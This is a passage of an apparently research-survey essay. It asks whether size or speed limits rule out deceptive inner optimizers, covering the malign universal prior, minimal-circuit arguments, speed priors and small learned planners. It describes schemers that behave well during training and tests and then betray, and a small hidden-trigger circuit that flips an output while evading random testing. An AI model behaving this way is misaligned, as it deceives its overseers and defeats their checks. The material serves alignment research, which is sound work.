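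Suppose we use the Solomonoff prior to predict what somebody will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person. Another simulates our whole universe and picks out the typing. This may take fewer bits, because the universe's initial state was simpler than the person's current state. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours and reporting what the person types. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the third program may be the shortest. Its inhabitants could then report correctly for years and give a false prediction when someone is relying on it for an important decision.

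Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent inhabitants might take only 16 bytes to specify: 6 for the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours), 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that picks which cell to read. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a small pattern that gives rise to intelligence, and Xu's range for the total goes up to 1,000 bytes. Xu thinks describing the circumstances of an important decision would take far more, about a million bytes.

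Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because nobody has to write the betrayal into it. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants decide on the betrayal themselves.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a better objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone using it. They could at most find somebody using a practical approximation, which has to penalize slow programs. A program that simulates a universe is extremely slow, so its inhabitants would have almost no influence on the predictions they could foresee. A commenter replies that influence doesn't require a full simulation, since an expert advising a government can guess how officials choose between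 advisers without building a copy of the government. That is true, but it doesn't explain how such a slow program would get much weight.

Cole Wyeth had dismissed the malign prior argument but partly changed position in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer somebody built to make decisions. Its prior allows equally for data from the inside of a star. A program that simulates manipulative aliens needs almost no extra length to specify that the data belongs to a decision-maker, because the aliens simulate only decision-makers. Wyeth still thinks the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the aliens' universe would have to be simple and produce life fairly quickly, and the aliens would need enormous computing power and a strong interest in influencing other universes.

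In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed considering only programs of up to N bits that run for up to T steps. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any program P in the set by at most about K(P) bits, where K(P) is P's description length. Another commenter replied that a deceptive program would stay within this limit, because it would predict well almost all the time and could choose when to be wrong. A simple calculation supports this reply. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error. If the best honest predictor is 1,000 bits long, the limit allows about a hundred such mistakes, and one could be enough to do serious harm.

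The Solomonoff prior is an extreme case because it ignores running time. The commenter who defended the argument against nostalgebraist conceded that a predictor that made the best use of its computing time shouldn't contain such agents, since no agent could predict better than the alternatives.

### Can one delete the scheming?

Christiano also conjectured, in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves an inner optimizer with its own agenda. He made this more definite by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, could be such an optimizer.

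His intuition was that it couldn't. Suppose the circuit contains an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own goals. Some of the circuit's gates compute whether to predict well, and during training the result is always "yes". Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts at least as well and can't switch to predicting badly, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest.

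The argument matters only if circuits can meet the specification while behaving differently. If the specification fixes the right output for every input, all circuits that meet it behave identically, so the smallest is as harmful as the largest. If it requires only a certain level of accuracy, or covers only the training inputs, different circuits can make different mistakes. The hope is that the smallest circuit has no gates to spare for making its mistakes strategically.

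This is hard to prove because the scheming and the useful work may not be in separate parts of the circuit. Cryptographers study how to obfuscate a circuit, which means scrambling it so that nobody can feasibly work out what its parts do. The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture is to give a procedure that removes the unnecessary parts from any circuit containing an agent, but no efficient procedure can do this if the circuit is obfuscated. That rules out most of the obvious proof strategies, because they would produce an efficient procedure. The conjecture could still be true, since it only requires that a smaller circuit exist, even if no efficient procedure can find it.

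The conjecture also needs a better definition of the problems it covers. If the job is to predict a chess player's moves, the smallest circuit may have to contain a planner because the player plans. Christiano wanted to exclude such cases by considering only "generic" problems, but it isn't clear how to define "generic".

### Upstream and downstream daemons

People discussing Christiano's question also distinguished two kinds of inner optimizer. Suppose engineers select for a result X, and the inner optimizer has a different goal, Y.

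- A *downstream daemon* pursues X because X leads to Y. For example, it predicts well because good predictors survive training.
- An *upstream daemon* pursues Y directly, and Y happens to lead to X during training. Humans are like this in relation to evolution.

Christiano's deletion argument applies only to downstream daemons, because it removes the reasoning that connects Y to X, and an upstream daemon doesn't do that reasoning. A preference for small circuits may even encourage upstream daemons. An animal that had to deduce the value of each meal from a desire for descendants would need a much larger brain than one that got hungry. The smallest circuit that produces a result may therefore pursue convenient subgoals, and keep pursuing them in new surroundings where they no longer lead to that result.

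Christiano considered upstream daemons more likely but easier to deal with. If Y leads to X in training but not in slightly different situations, testing a wide range of situations should reveal the problem. A downstream daemon that knows about the tests will pass them all. The deletion argument, if it works, rules out downstream daemons, which are the more dangerous kind, but a circuit without them may still be harmful.

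### Hubinger's argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive

In his 2019 post, Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit could be deceptive. If the tasks are varied enough, he reasoned, the smallest circuit may have to learn how to do each one as it comes up, and nothing guarantees that what it learns will be safe.

Take N tasks, each with its own states, actions and rewards, and let V_i(C) be the reward that a circuit C can expect to earn on task i. Let C be the smallest circuit whose average reward reaches some threshold v:

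(V_1(C) + … + V_N(C)) / N ≥ v

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that C works by learning. It reads some information about the task, such as a set of labelled pictures, searches for a policy that does well, and then runs that policy. The second is that on at least one of the tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Hubinger then combines the tasks into a single large one:

1. Put the states of all N tasks side by side, without any moves that lead from one task to another.
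2. Begin each run by choosing one of the N tasks at random, and keep that task's actions and rewards.
3. The reward that any circuit can expect on the large task is now its average over the N tasks. A circuit therefore reaches v on the large task exactly when it reaches v on average over the N tasks, so C is the smallest circuit that does so.
4. Some runs begin in the task where C finds a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore sometimes deceptive.

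One might expect the smallest circuit to look for small policies, which would bring Christiano's deletion argument back in. But the quickest way to search doesn't usually find the quickest policy, just as somebody rushing to catch a train doesn't stop to calculate the shortest route to the front door. Suppose the circuit tries n candidates, using m gates to generate each one, f to run it and l to score it, and then f* gates to run the winner. The total is

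n(m + f + l) + f*

If n is a million and the winner is no larger than a typical candidate, running the winner accounts for less than a millionth of the total. Removing some scheming from the winner would save almost nothing, and finding a winner without any could easily require more gates than it saved.

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works just as well for any other property, such as "plays chess badly". The proof also doesn't use the assumption that C learns. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit also has that property. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a collection of one.

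Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, but said the story about learning makes the assumptions plausible for deception in particular. I think he is right, which means the argument depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. The averaging also makes the second assumption easier to satisfy. With a million tasks, rewards between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.999, a circuit could earn nothing on a thousand tasks and still pass.

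### The lookup-table objection

The first assumption is more doubtful. Another commenter asked why the smallest or fastest circuit would learn a policy when it could already contain one. People use machine learning to build image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but a minimal circuit doesn't have to be something a person could write. It could identify its task and then run the best policy for that task. In the extreme case, it could look up each answer in a giant table. By the logic of Christiano's argument, a minimal circuit would also leave out the search for a policy, because that search is unnecessary work.

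Hubinger argues that choosing the smallest or fastest solution keeps out hidden agents when there are few tasks but not when there are many. A table of policies grows with every task, whereas a learner stays about the same size because it receives the information about each task as input. Suppose a good policy for one task takes a million gates. A learner might take 10^15, because a circuit needs separate gates for every step of learning. Storing the policies then takes fewer gates for up to about a billion tasks, and learning takes fewer beyond that.

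A billion is a small number for tasks of this kind. If each task comes with 300 examples labelled "yes" or "no", there are 2^300 possible sets of labels, far too many for a circuit to store a policy for each. Hubinger also gives the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. It would be surprising if any table could beat the usual method of repeatedly moving downhill.

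The commenter accepted that a table would eventually stop being the smallest solution, but doubted that search would take its place. The smallest circuit could instead consist of very good shortcuts that solve each problem fairly directly, without ever comparing policies. Nobody can rule this out, because showing that the smallest circuit has to search would require a circuit lower bound, a proof that no other method uses fewer gates, and the known lower bounds are tiny. Hubinger's argument therefore doesn't prove that minimal circuits are sometimes deceptive, but it gives a plausible way they could be, so Christiano's intuition can't by itself certify that a minimal circuit isn't deceptive.

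### Making the guarantee carry over

Hubinger concluded that the problem was "forwarding the guarantee". Choosing the smallest circuit selects for small size in the circuit as a whole but not in the policies it finds. Ideally, whatever scores best on a measure of size would also use that measure in its own searches, so that the same selection applies at every level.

One candidate is to allow only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate sends its output to just one other gate. Different tasks then can't easily share machinery. If they share none, the smallest tree for a collection of tasks has to contain the smallest tree for each task, because otherwise one could replace a part with a smaller one. This argument is only a sketch, since two tasks can still share a branch if the output of the gates above it depends on which task is running. Trees would also be much larger, because they have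 to recompute an intermediate result every time it is needed. Even adding two bits normally involves sending one signal to two places, so a program of any complexity would become impractically large.

Another idea is to give the AI system a tool that tests candidate policies with very little computation. The final policy would then account for most of the total computation, so penalizing the total would mostly penalize that policy. But the system might disguise other calculations as tests to reduce the penalty. Researchers who explored these and similar ideas in 2022 didn't find one that worked.

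### Trading length against time

Length seems to favour deception and speed to count against it, so the right mixture of the two might exclude it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three simplified programs that all perform equally well in training:

| Program | How it chooses its goal | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Stores roughly the intended goal | Medium | Shortest |
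| Slow deceiver | Stores a simple goal and works out each time that it should cooperate | Shortest | Longest |
| Fast deceiver | Stores both goals and checks whether training is over | Longest | Slightly longer than honest |

The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program. The slow deceiver is shorter than the honest program but takes more time, so the result depends on how heavily bits are weighted relative to steps. The post argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because rediscovery involves considering many wrong answers. It suggests training a system with very little time to think and increasing the time only until it performs well, in the hope that the honest program will succeed first.

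The exchange rate matters a great deal, and the term "speed prior" doesn't settle it. Hubinger uses it for a whole class of measures in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). In the version that Demski discusses in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018), the cost of a program p that runs for t steps is

|p| + log₂ t

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. Suppose the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to store and the slow deceiver's own goal takes 100, which is 900 fewer. If working out what the engineers want makes the deceiver run a thousand times longer, that adds only about 10 bits, so its total penalty is still much lower. A penalty on every step, or a strict time limit, could reverse the result. The outcome therefore depends on how a method penalizes time, not just on whether it penalizes both length and time.

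Demski nevertheless argues that this version would not favour deceptive agents, while calling the argument "very fake". Demski assumes that intelligence consists of brute-force search plus stored knowledge that shortens the search. Finding a k-bit answer by brute force takes about 2^k steps, which count as k bits. Storing the answer instead adds k bits to the program's length. Stored knowledge saves no more bits of search than it adds to the length, so an agent that searches for the answer never has a lower total than a program that contains it.

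The assumption is false for some problems, as a commenter showed with a standard example. Suppose a thousand equations relate a thousand unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes 2^1000 steps. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes about a billion, which counts as 30 bits. The program is short, and its length doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. A program that solves the equations therefore takes far fewer bits in total than one that stores the thousand-bit answer. Demski's argument fails whenever a short, clever method exists, and one may well exist for planning.

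Even a perfect exchange rate would leave three problems. The comparison assumes that training finds the best-scoring program, but an inner optimizer might acquire the wrong goal early on and then protect it. A system that keeps memories between tasks can work out once that it should cooperate and then reuse that conclusion, which makes the extra time per task negligible. The "honest" program's goal need only match the intended one in training, so the program could still be an upstream daemon.

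### Does training prefer small or fast programs?

Ordinary training doesn't select the smallest circuit, and Hubinger doubts that anyone would want it to. As a network gets larger, its performance on new examples often improves, then gets worse, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. In the translation experiments that Hubinger cites, performance is worst at about the size where the network can first fit its training data perfectly, so the smallest network that fits the data would be nearly the worst one.

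Hubinger concludes that simple explanations fit the real world better than fast ones, and that companies will not accept a strong preference for speed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smallest network that training can fit to the data may be far larger than the smallest circuit that fits it. But other priors that Hubinger has considered have a similar problem, since almost all of them favour something like a lookup table, which is no use for new inputs.

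The original argument for inner optimizers depends on training favouring short programs, which is also disputed. Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that it mostly doesn't. Human programmers like short programs because they are easier to write, but training adjusts a calculation of fixed size, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Replacing a stored policy with a search for one shortens the program but uses steps and memory that could have gone towards a better policy. Vendrov expects training to produce large collections of shortcuts, except in settings such as random mazes where few shortcuts exist. This would undermine Hubinger's first assumption, at least for typical networks.

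John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replies that Vendrov has the wrong kind of search in mind. People planning a trip to the shops first find a free hour, because time is their tightest constraint, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be, rather than comparing thousands of complete plans. Solving an easier version of a problem helps guide the search for a full solution, and this method works for many different goals. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. A search routine that accepts any goal can also call itself to solve parts of a problem, so one compact routine can replace many separate ones.

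Wentworth also argues that training should favour compact routines. If a routine needs fewer of a network's settings, more of the others can vary without affecting it. A compact routine therefore appears in a larger share of the possible combinations of settings, so training is more likely to find it.

The point about general tricks persuaded Vendrov to expect more inner search than before. He thought the point about routines that call themselves applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back in and reuse the same layers. Researchers later found planning in networks that play Sokoban, which fits this view because those networks are recurrent. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favours settings with small numerical values rather than short descriptions. If it favoured short descriptions, he argued, engineers should be able to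 shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed only about 2 before performance fell sharply.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of 2 is already a large effect. If half of the directions in which a network's settings can change make no difference, the working region is enormous. Those directions may also involve many settings at once, and then engineers can't remove them by deleting individual settings. Bushnaq had some mathematical results suggesting that small values and short descriptions may be related, and Vendrov said that a proof of this would change his mind. So the safety of preferring small programs depends partly on an unresolved question about what kinds of programs training already tends to produce.

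### Just above the minimum

Even if Christiano's conjecture is true for the smallest circuit that does a job, engineers will rarely have that circuit, because finding it is extremely difficult. They would have to settle for one that is nearly the smallest, which could still contain a hidden agent.

Suppose a safe circuit does a job with the fewest possible gates. Nineteen more gates can check whether 20 of the input bits match a secret pattern, and one more can flip an output bit when they match. Random inputs match about once in a million times, so ordinary testing would probably miss the change. If the output bit controls a floodgate, those 20 extra gates have made the circuit dangerous. They could do the same to a circuit with a trillion gates, where nobody would notice an extra 20. Each further gate can check one more input bit, which halves the chance that a random test sets off the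 trigger.

With a proven size limit, engineers wouldn't need to find the smallest circuit. If every circuit with fewer than n₀ gates is safe, a wasteful circuit under that limit is as safe as an efficient one.

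## How small are the circuits that do general computation in neural networks?

Researchers can count the parts of a trained network that do a particular job, which gives some idea of how large a planner is in practice. The smallest circuit that could do the same job is probably much smaller, but engineers can't find it.

There are three kinds of evidence that small networks can do general computation, and they support different conclusions. Engineers have set a network's weights by hand so that it runs any program given as input. They have also written prompts that make an ordinary language model simulate a universal machine. Finally, training has produced networks that plan, although nobody designed them to. The third kind of evidence matters most for a subprocess found by a search.

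### Building a computer out of a transformer

Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one position in the sequence to another. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

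In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights so that it works as a computer with a single instruction, SUBLEQ(A, B, C). The instruction subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B, saves the result at B, and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or less. Any program can be written using only this instruction. For example, to add x to y, one subtracts x from a spare cell that holds 0, which leaves −x there, and then subtracts −x from y.

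The network has 9 layers and 2 attention heads, and each pass through it carries out one instruction. A loop outside the network feeds the output back in as the next input. The program, its data and its working space are all in the input sequence, so longer programs don't need more layers, but they do need slightly longer lists of numbers to represent each position in the sequence, because every position needs an address. Versions with 13 layers can invert a matrix or train another small network described in the input.

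Later designs are smaller or simpler. *ALTA* (2024) needs 3 layers per instruction and lets programs rewrite their own instructions, which the original design did not. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) uses no attention, and its 23 layers process numbers one bit at a time.

These networks, like the 23-byte universal machine, are small because the program is somewhere else. Giannou and colleagues also warn that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. The construction proves that such a network exists but gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

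### One layer and a long window

Proofs that neural networks can do general computation differ in where they put the memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an older approach that stores the Turing machine's whole tape in the digits of the network's internal numbers. Those numbers need more digits when the computation needs more memory, so the network isn't really a fixed size.

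*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a transformer with one layer, one attention head and a fixed number of bits. It can run any given Turing machine if its context window, the stretch of recent tokens it can read, is long enough.

The proof uses Post machines, which have a finite table of rules and a queue of symbols. At each step, a Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a loop, so Post machines can do everything Turing machines can. A transformer's window works like a queue, because each new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. In Li and Wang's construction, the attention head fetches the oldest token, the newest token records the machine's current state, and the feed-forward network looks up what to write next. If the state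 takes c bits, each token is a list of c + 8 numbers. A thousand states take 10 bits, so a Post machine with that many needs only 18 numbers per token.

The window has to be roughly as long as the stretch of tape the computation uses, but it need not grow with the running time. Li and Wang prove that fixed-size transformers with a window of about s tokens can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with about s cells of tape. Solving a Sokoban puzzle, for example, needs modest memory but, as far as anyone knows, can take an enormous amount of time on large boards.

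Li and Wang's transformer is fixed except for the markers that identify the oldest token, which have to change when the window gets longer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single, completely fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete. A window of fixed length can hold only finitely many sequences, so the network must eventually halt or repeat itself. This limit offers no practical protection, because with 1,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, the network could go through as many as 10^3000 sequences before that happens.

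Li and Wang also assume an attention head that picks out exactly one position, whereas real heads blend several. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers* covers the realistic case. Longer computations then require more precise attention weights, but the precision grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 6 for a billion billion steps.

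Li and Wang point out that a network like this could run Levin's universal search. The search runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, to solve problems whose answers are easy to check. So a tiny network could contain a fully general problem-solver, but it would be about as impractical as the short program that runs every other program in rotation.

### Prompting a language model to imitate a universal machine

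A user of a commercial language model can choose its prompt but not its weights. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a prompt that makes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulate the Neary–Woods machine with 15 states and 2 symbols.

They first translated the machine into a Lag system, a relative of the tag systems that many small universal machines run. At each step, a Lag system reads the first two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Language models similarly read text and add to the end of it. The translation has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each symbol combines the contents of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps move the head.

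The prompt contained the complete list of rules. At each step, a simple loop outside the model added the next two symbols to the prompt, appended the model's reply to the string, and moved along by one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so the same prompt always gave the same reply. They then tested the model on the left-hand side of each of the 2,027 rules, and it replied correctly every time.

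Those 2,027 checks cover every step of every possible computation, however long, because the model only ever receives the list of rules and two symbols. But they don't show what the whole system will do, because it can run any program, and so no algorithm can decide for every starting string whether it will halt. A safety check that approved each reply separately would have the same weakness, because being able to predict each reply doesn't always let you predict what the model will do in a loop.

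The system is also extraordinarily slow. The string rotates in only one direction, so moving the machine's head one cell to the right in a string of n symbols takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

steps. For 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to the language model to carry out one step of the universal machine, which is itself very slow at imitating other machines.

This takes little intelligence, since the model only looks up entries in a list. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three, could do the same job. The system is universal mainly because of the loop and the string, which can grow without limit. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules lengthen the string, by appending two symbols while deleting one, and without them the system would not be universal.

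### Universal before any training

Google has since withdrawn that version of Gemini, so nobody can repeat the check on it. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, redid the check with Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. They reduced the list to 1,857 rules on 249 symbols. They used an automated search to look for a prompt that worked for every rule, revising it based on the rules the model got wrong.

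They then did the same with untrained networks, whose random weights they never changed. They trained only an encoder, which turns each of the 249 symbols into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the network's output back into a symbol. The goal was to get the right output for all 1,857 rules. The team tried three types of network, each with 30 sets of random weights. With lists of 64 numbers, every attempt succeeded within 20,000 rounds of training, and some took only about 1,000.

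Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training only makes language models easier to program and isn't what makes them universal. That seems right, but their result is better evidence that universality is easy to achieve than of what untrained networks can do. Random weights contain no information about the rules, so that information must be in the encoder and decoder. At this size, the encoded symbols alone take up 15,936 numbers (249 × 64), more than the roughly 12,000 weights that an attention layer working with lists of 64 numbers needs for its heads.

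If nearly any network becomes universal with a suitable code and a loop around it, a size limit can't be justified by arguing that small networks can't do certain computations. The argument would have to be based on what small networks compute without that code and loop.

### An algorithm that training found

The simplest well-understood example of a learned algorithm is modular addition, or addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a small transformer they had trained to add on a 113-hour clock. The training data contained only about a third of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums, but the transformer eventually got nearly all of them right.

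The network turns each number into an angle. For some whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b, then multiplies and combines the results according to a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives sin(w(a + b)). The network has now added the two angles, and going past a full circle takes care of the clock automatically. It then gives each possible answer c the score

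cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong one. At k = 1, an answer off by one hour scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Different frequencies have different near misses, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. At k = 41, an answer off by one hour scores −0.65. An answer off by 11 hours scores 0.998 at k = 41, but only 0.82 at k = 1.

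The network learned to use trigonometry during training, without anyone programming it in. At first it memorised the sums it had seen. The general method took over much later, helped by a penalty on large weights. In this case, a preference for small numerical values did favour a compact rule over a table of stored answers, which is the connection Vendrov doubted. The learned method is still far from the shortest program, since a programmer could write (a + b) % 113.

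### Planning with half a million parameters

Planning is harder than addition because it takes many steps that depend on one another. The best-studied learned planners are still the Sokoban networks. The one that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed has 1.29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), according to the team's earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). About 0.8 million of these are in the final part, which turns the finished plan into a move. The rest, which reads the board and makes the plan, has roughly half a million parameters, or about 2 megabytes at 32 bits each.

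The basic operation is much smaller than that. The network extends paths using 3 × 3 tables of nine weights, and it applies each table unchanged to every square of the board. One of these tables can spread the plan "push right" from a square to its neighbour. The network has many such tables, for different directions and for turning corners.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan they could read from the network's activity affected its play. They built levels with a short and a long route to a solution, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered its activity at a few squares, adding the pattern that their classifiers associated with a route through those squares or with no route there. They counted the edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

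The table shows how often this worked over 200 levels of each kind, for edits to each of the network's three layers. The control edits used random patterns of the same strength.

| Layer edited | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues had found the individual channels that carry the plan, so they needed no classifiers. Editing the channels for box movements changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, and editing the channels that hold only the next move did so in over 98%. To test the backtracking, they made the negative signal positive in one level where a path ran into a wall, and the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

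Understanding the mechanism also let the team extend it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to keep longer paths stable. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately, so the planner wasn't a fluke of one training run.

It is less clear whether all this amounts to search. In 2024, the same team tentatively concluded that the network did not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They looked for a record of each plan's value and found none. The later paper describes something closer to search, in which competing paths suppress one another until the strongest dominates. The network still doesn't keep a list of complete plans with a score for each, as a textbook search program might. Anyone who wants to use size to rule out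 inner search would first have to decide whether this counts as search.

These networks save space by reusing the same layers. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the design, compared nine separate layers with three layers used three times. After a billion steps of training, the nine-layer version solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, and the three-layer version, with far fewer parameters, solved 91.5%. The network can also gain extra computation during a game. It sometimes walks in circles before a push, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does. A limit on the computation per move therefore wouldn't limit the total computation behind a plan.

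Planning may not require repetition, however. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a standard design with no recurrent connections, which makes it less likely that learned planning is peculiar to recurrent networks.

### Smaller circuits in sparse networks

A Sokoban planner needs at most as many weights as the Sokoban network has, and probably far fewer. Ordinary training does little to keep mechanisms compact, so a network may use many more weights than a simple task needs.

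Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They chose simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The part that remained is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for one behaviour.

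On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. The team also tried removing only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely, so the rest of the network couldn't easily do it alone. There was no single correct size, though, because a larger circuit could always match the network's behaviour more accurately. It is harder to say whether a circuit in an ordinary network has a definite size at all.

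*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for an explanation of each weight on its own. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks, but not in ordinary ones. Such explanations would help anyone trying to prove that a small component is harmless.

A 16-fold reduction in circuit size matters for size limits. Suppose engineers find that the smallest planner in their ordinary networks has half a million parameters, so they ban unexplained components with more than 100,000. If planners can shrink as much as these circuits did, one could fit into about 31,000 parameters and be allowed. Nobody knows whether planners can shrink that much, because these circuits close quotation marks, which is far simpler than planning.

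### Seven million parameters and many passes

Tiny recursive models show how much repetition can achieve on a wider range of problems. Their main test is ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a network with 2 layers and 7 million parameters that solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Much stronger language models have come out since then, but the scores are still high for such a small network. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, lists the work as the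 first-place paper.

The network starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and some working notes, all stored as lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. If each cycle updates the notes six times and the answer once, the network runs 7 × 16 = 112 times, which makes a chain of 224 layers. As with the short programs discussed earlier, the small size requires a long running time, although here it is still practical.

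An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and used two networks that ran at different speeds. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attributed most of its success to repetition and little to the hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler network did better with about a quarter of the parameters. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen variations on the idea.

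The figure of 7 million excludes the separate list of learned numbers, called a task embedding, that these models store for each task, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). The models are also trained from scratch on the competition's puzzles. A tiny recursive model is therefore specialized for one family of puzzles, whereas the language models it beat could also write essays and computer code. The comparison shows that a small network can solve such puzzles, but not that it can match a large network's breadth.

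### From planning to harm

A language model with 100 billion parameters could hold 200,000 copies of a planner the size of the Sokoban network's. No practical limit on component size would exclude a planner that small. Engineers who want to rule out harmful agency by size will have to argue that it needs something much bigger than a planner.

One candidate is a flexible goal. The Sokoban network starts its backward paths at the target squares because its weights respond to the colour of those squares. Bush and colleagues could change the route it took, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. None of these experiments found a routine that accepted any goal, as Wentworth describes, which would be more worrying. Such a routine might not be much larger, since in ordinary software a path-finder that takes its destination as an input is hardly longer than one with a fixed destination.

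Knowledge of the world is a better candidate. Pushing a box changes only a couple of neighbouring squares, so nine numbers can describe most of what happens. Predicting how a person will respond to a message, or how a company's computers will respond to an intrusion, takes far more. Bush and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The answer may depend mostly on how much the agent has to know about that environment.

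If most of the bits that harmful agency requires encode knowledge, a small network on its own may well be harmless even if it plans. This reasoning doesn't apply to a small planner inside a large language model, because the rest of the network already contains that knowledge.

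## Can the size of a learned subroutine be measured?

A limit on the size of planners inside a language model works only if engineers can find each planner and agree on how big it is. In ordinary software, a subroutine has a name, a beginning and an end. Training spreads a subroutine over many weights, some of which also have other functions, and leaves no record of which weights belong to it.

### Parameters, rank and the local learning coefficient

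The simplest measure is the number of parts in a network circuit, but researchers can choose what counts as a part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small works out that "Mary" should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, each with 196,608 weights, so it has 26 parts if they count heads or about 5 million if they count weights. Counting edges, the connections between heads, would give a third number.

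The rank of a table of weights is the number of independent combinations of its inputs that its output depends on. If a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has rank 10, it can be written as the product of a 1,000 × 10 table and a 10 × 1,000 table, which takes 20,000 numbers instead of a million. However, adding a tiny amount of random noise to every weight raises the rank to 1,000 and hardly changes what the table does. Anyone who uses rank therefore has to decide which contributions are small enough to ignore.

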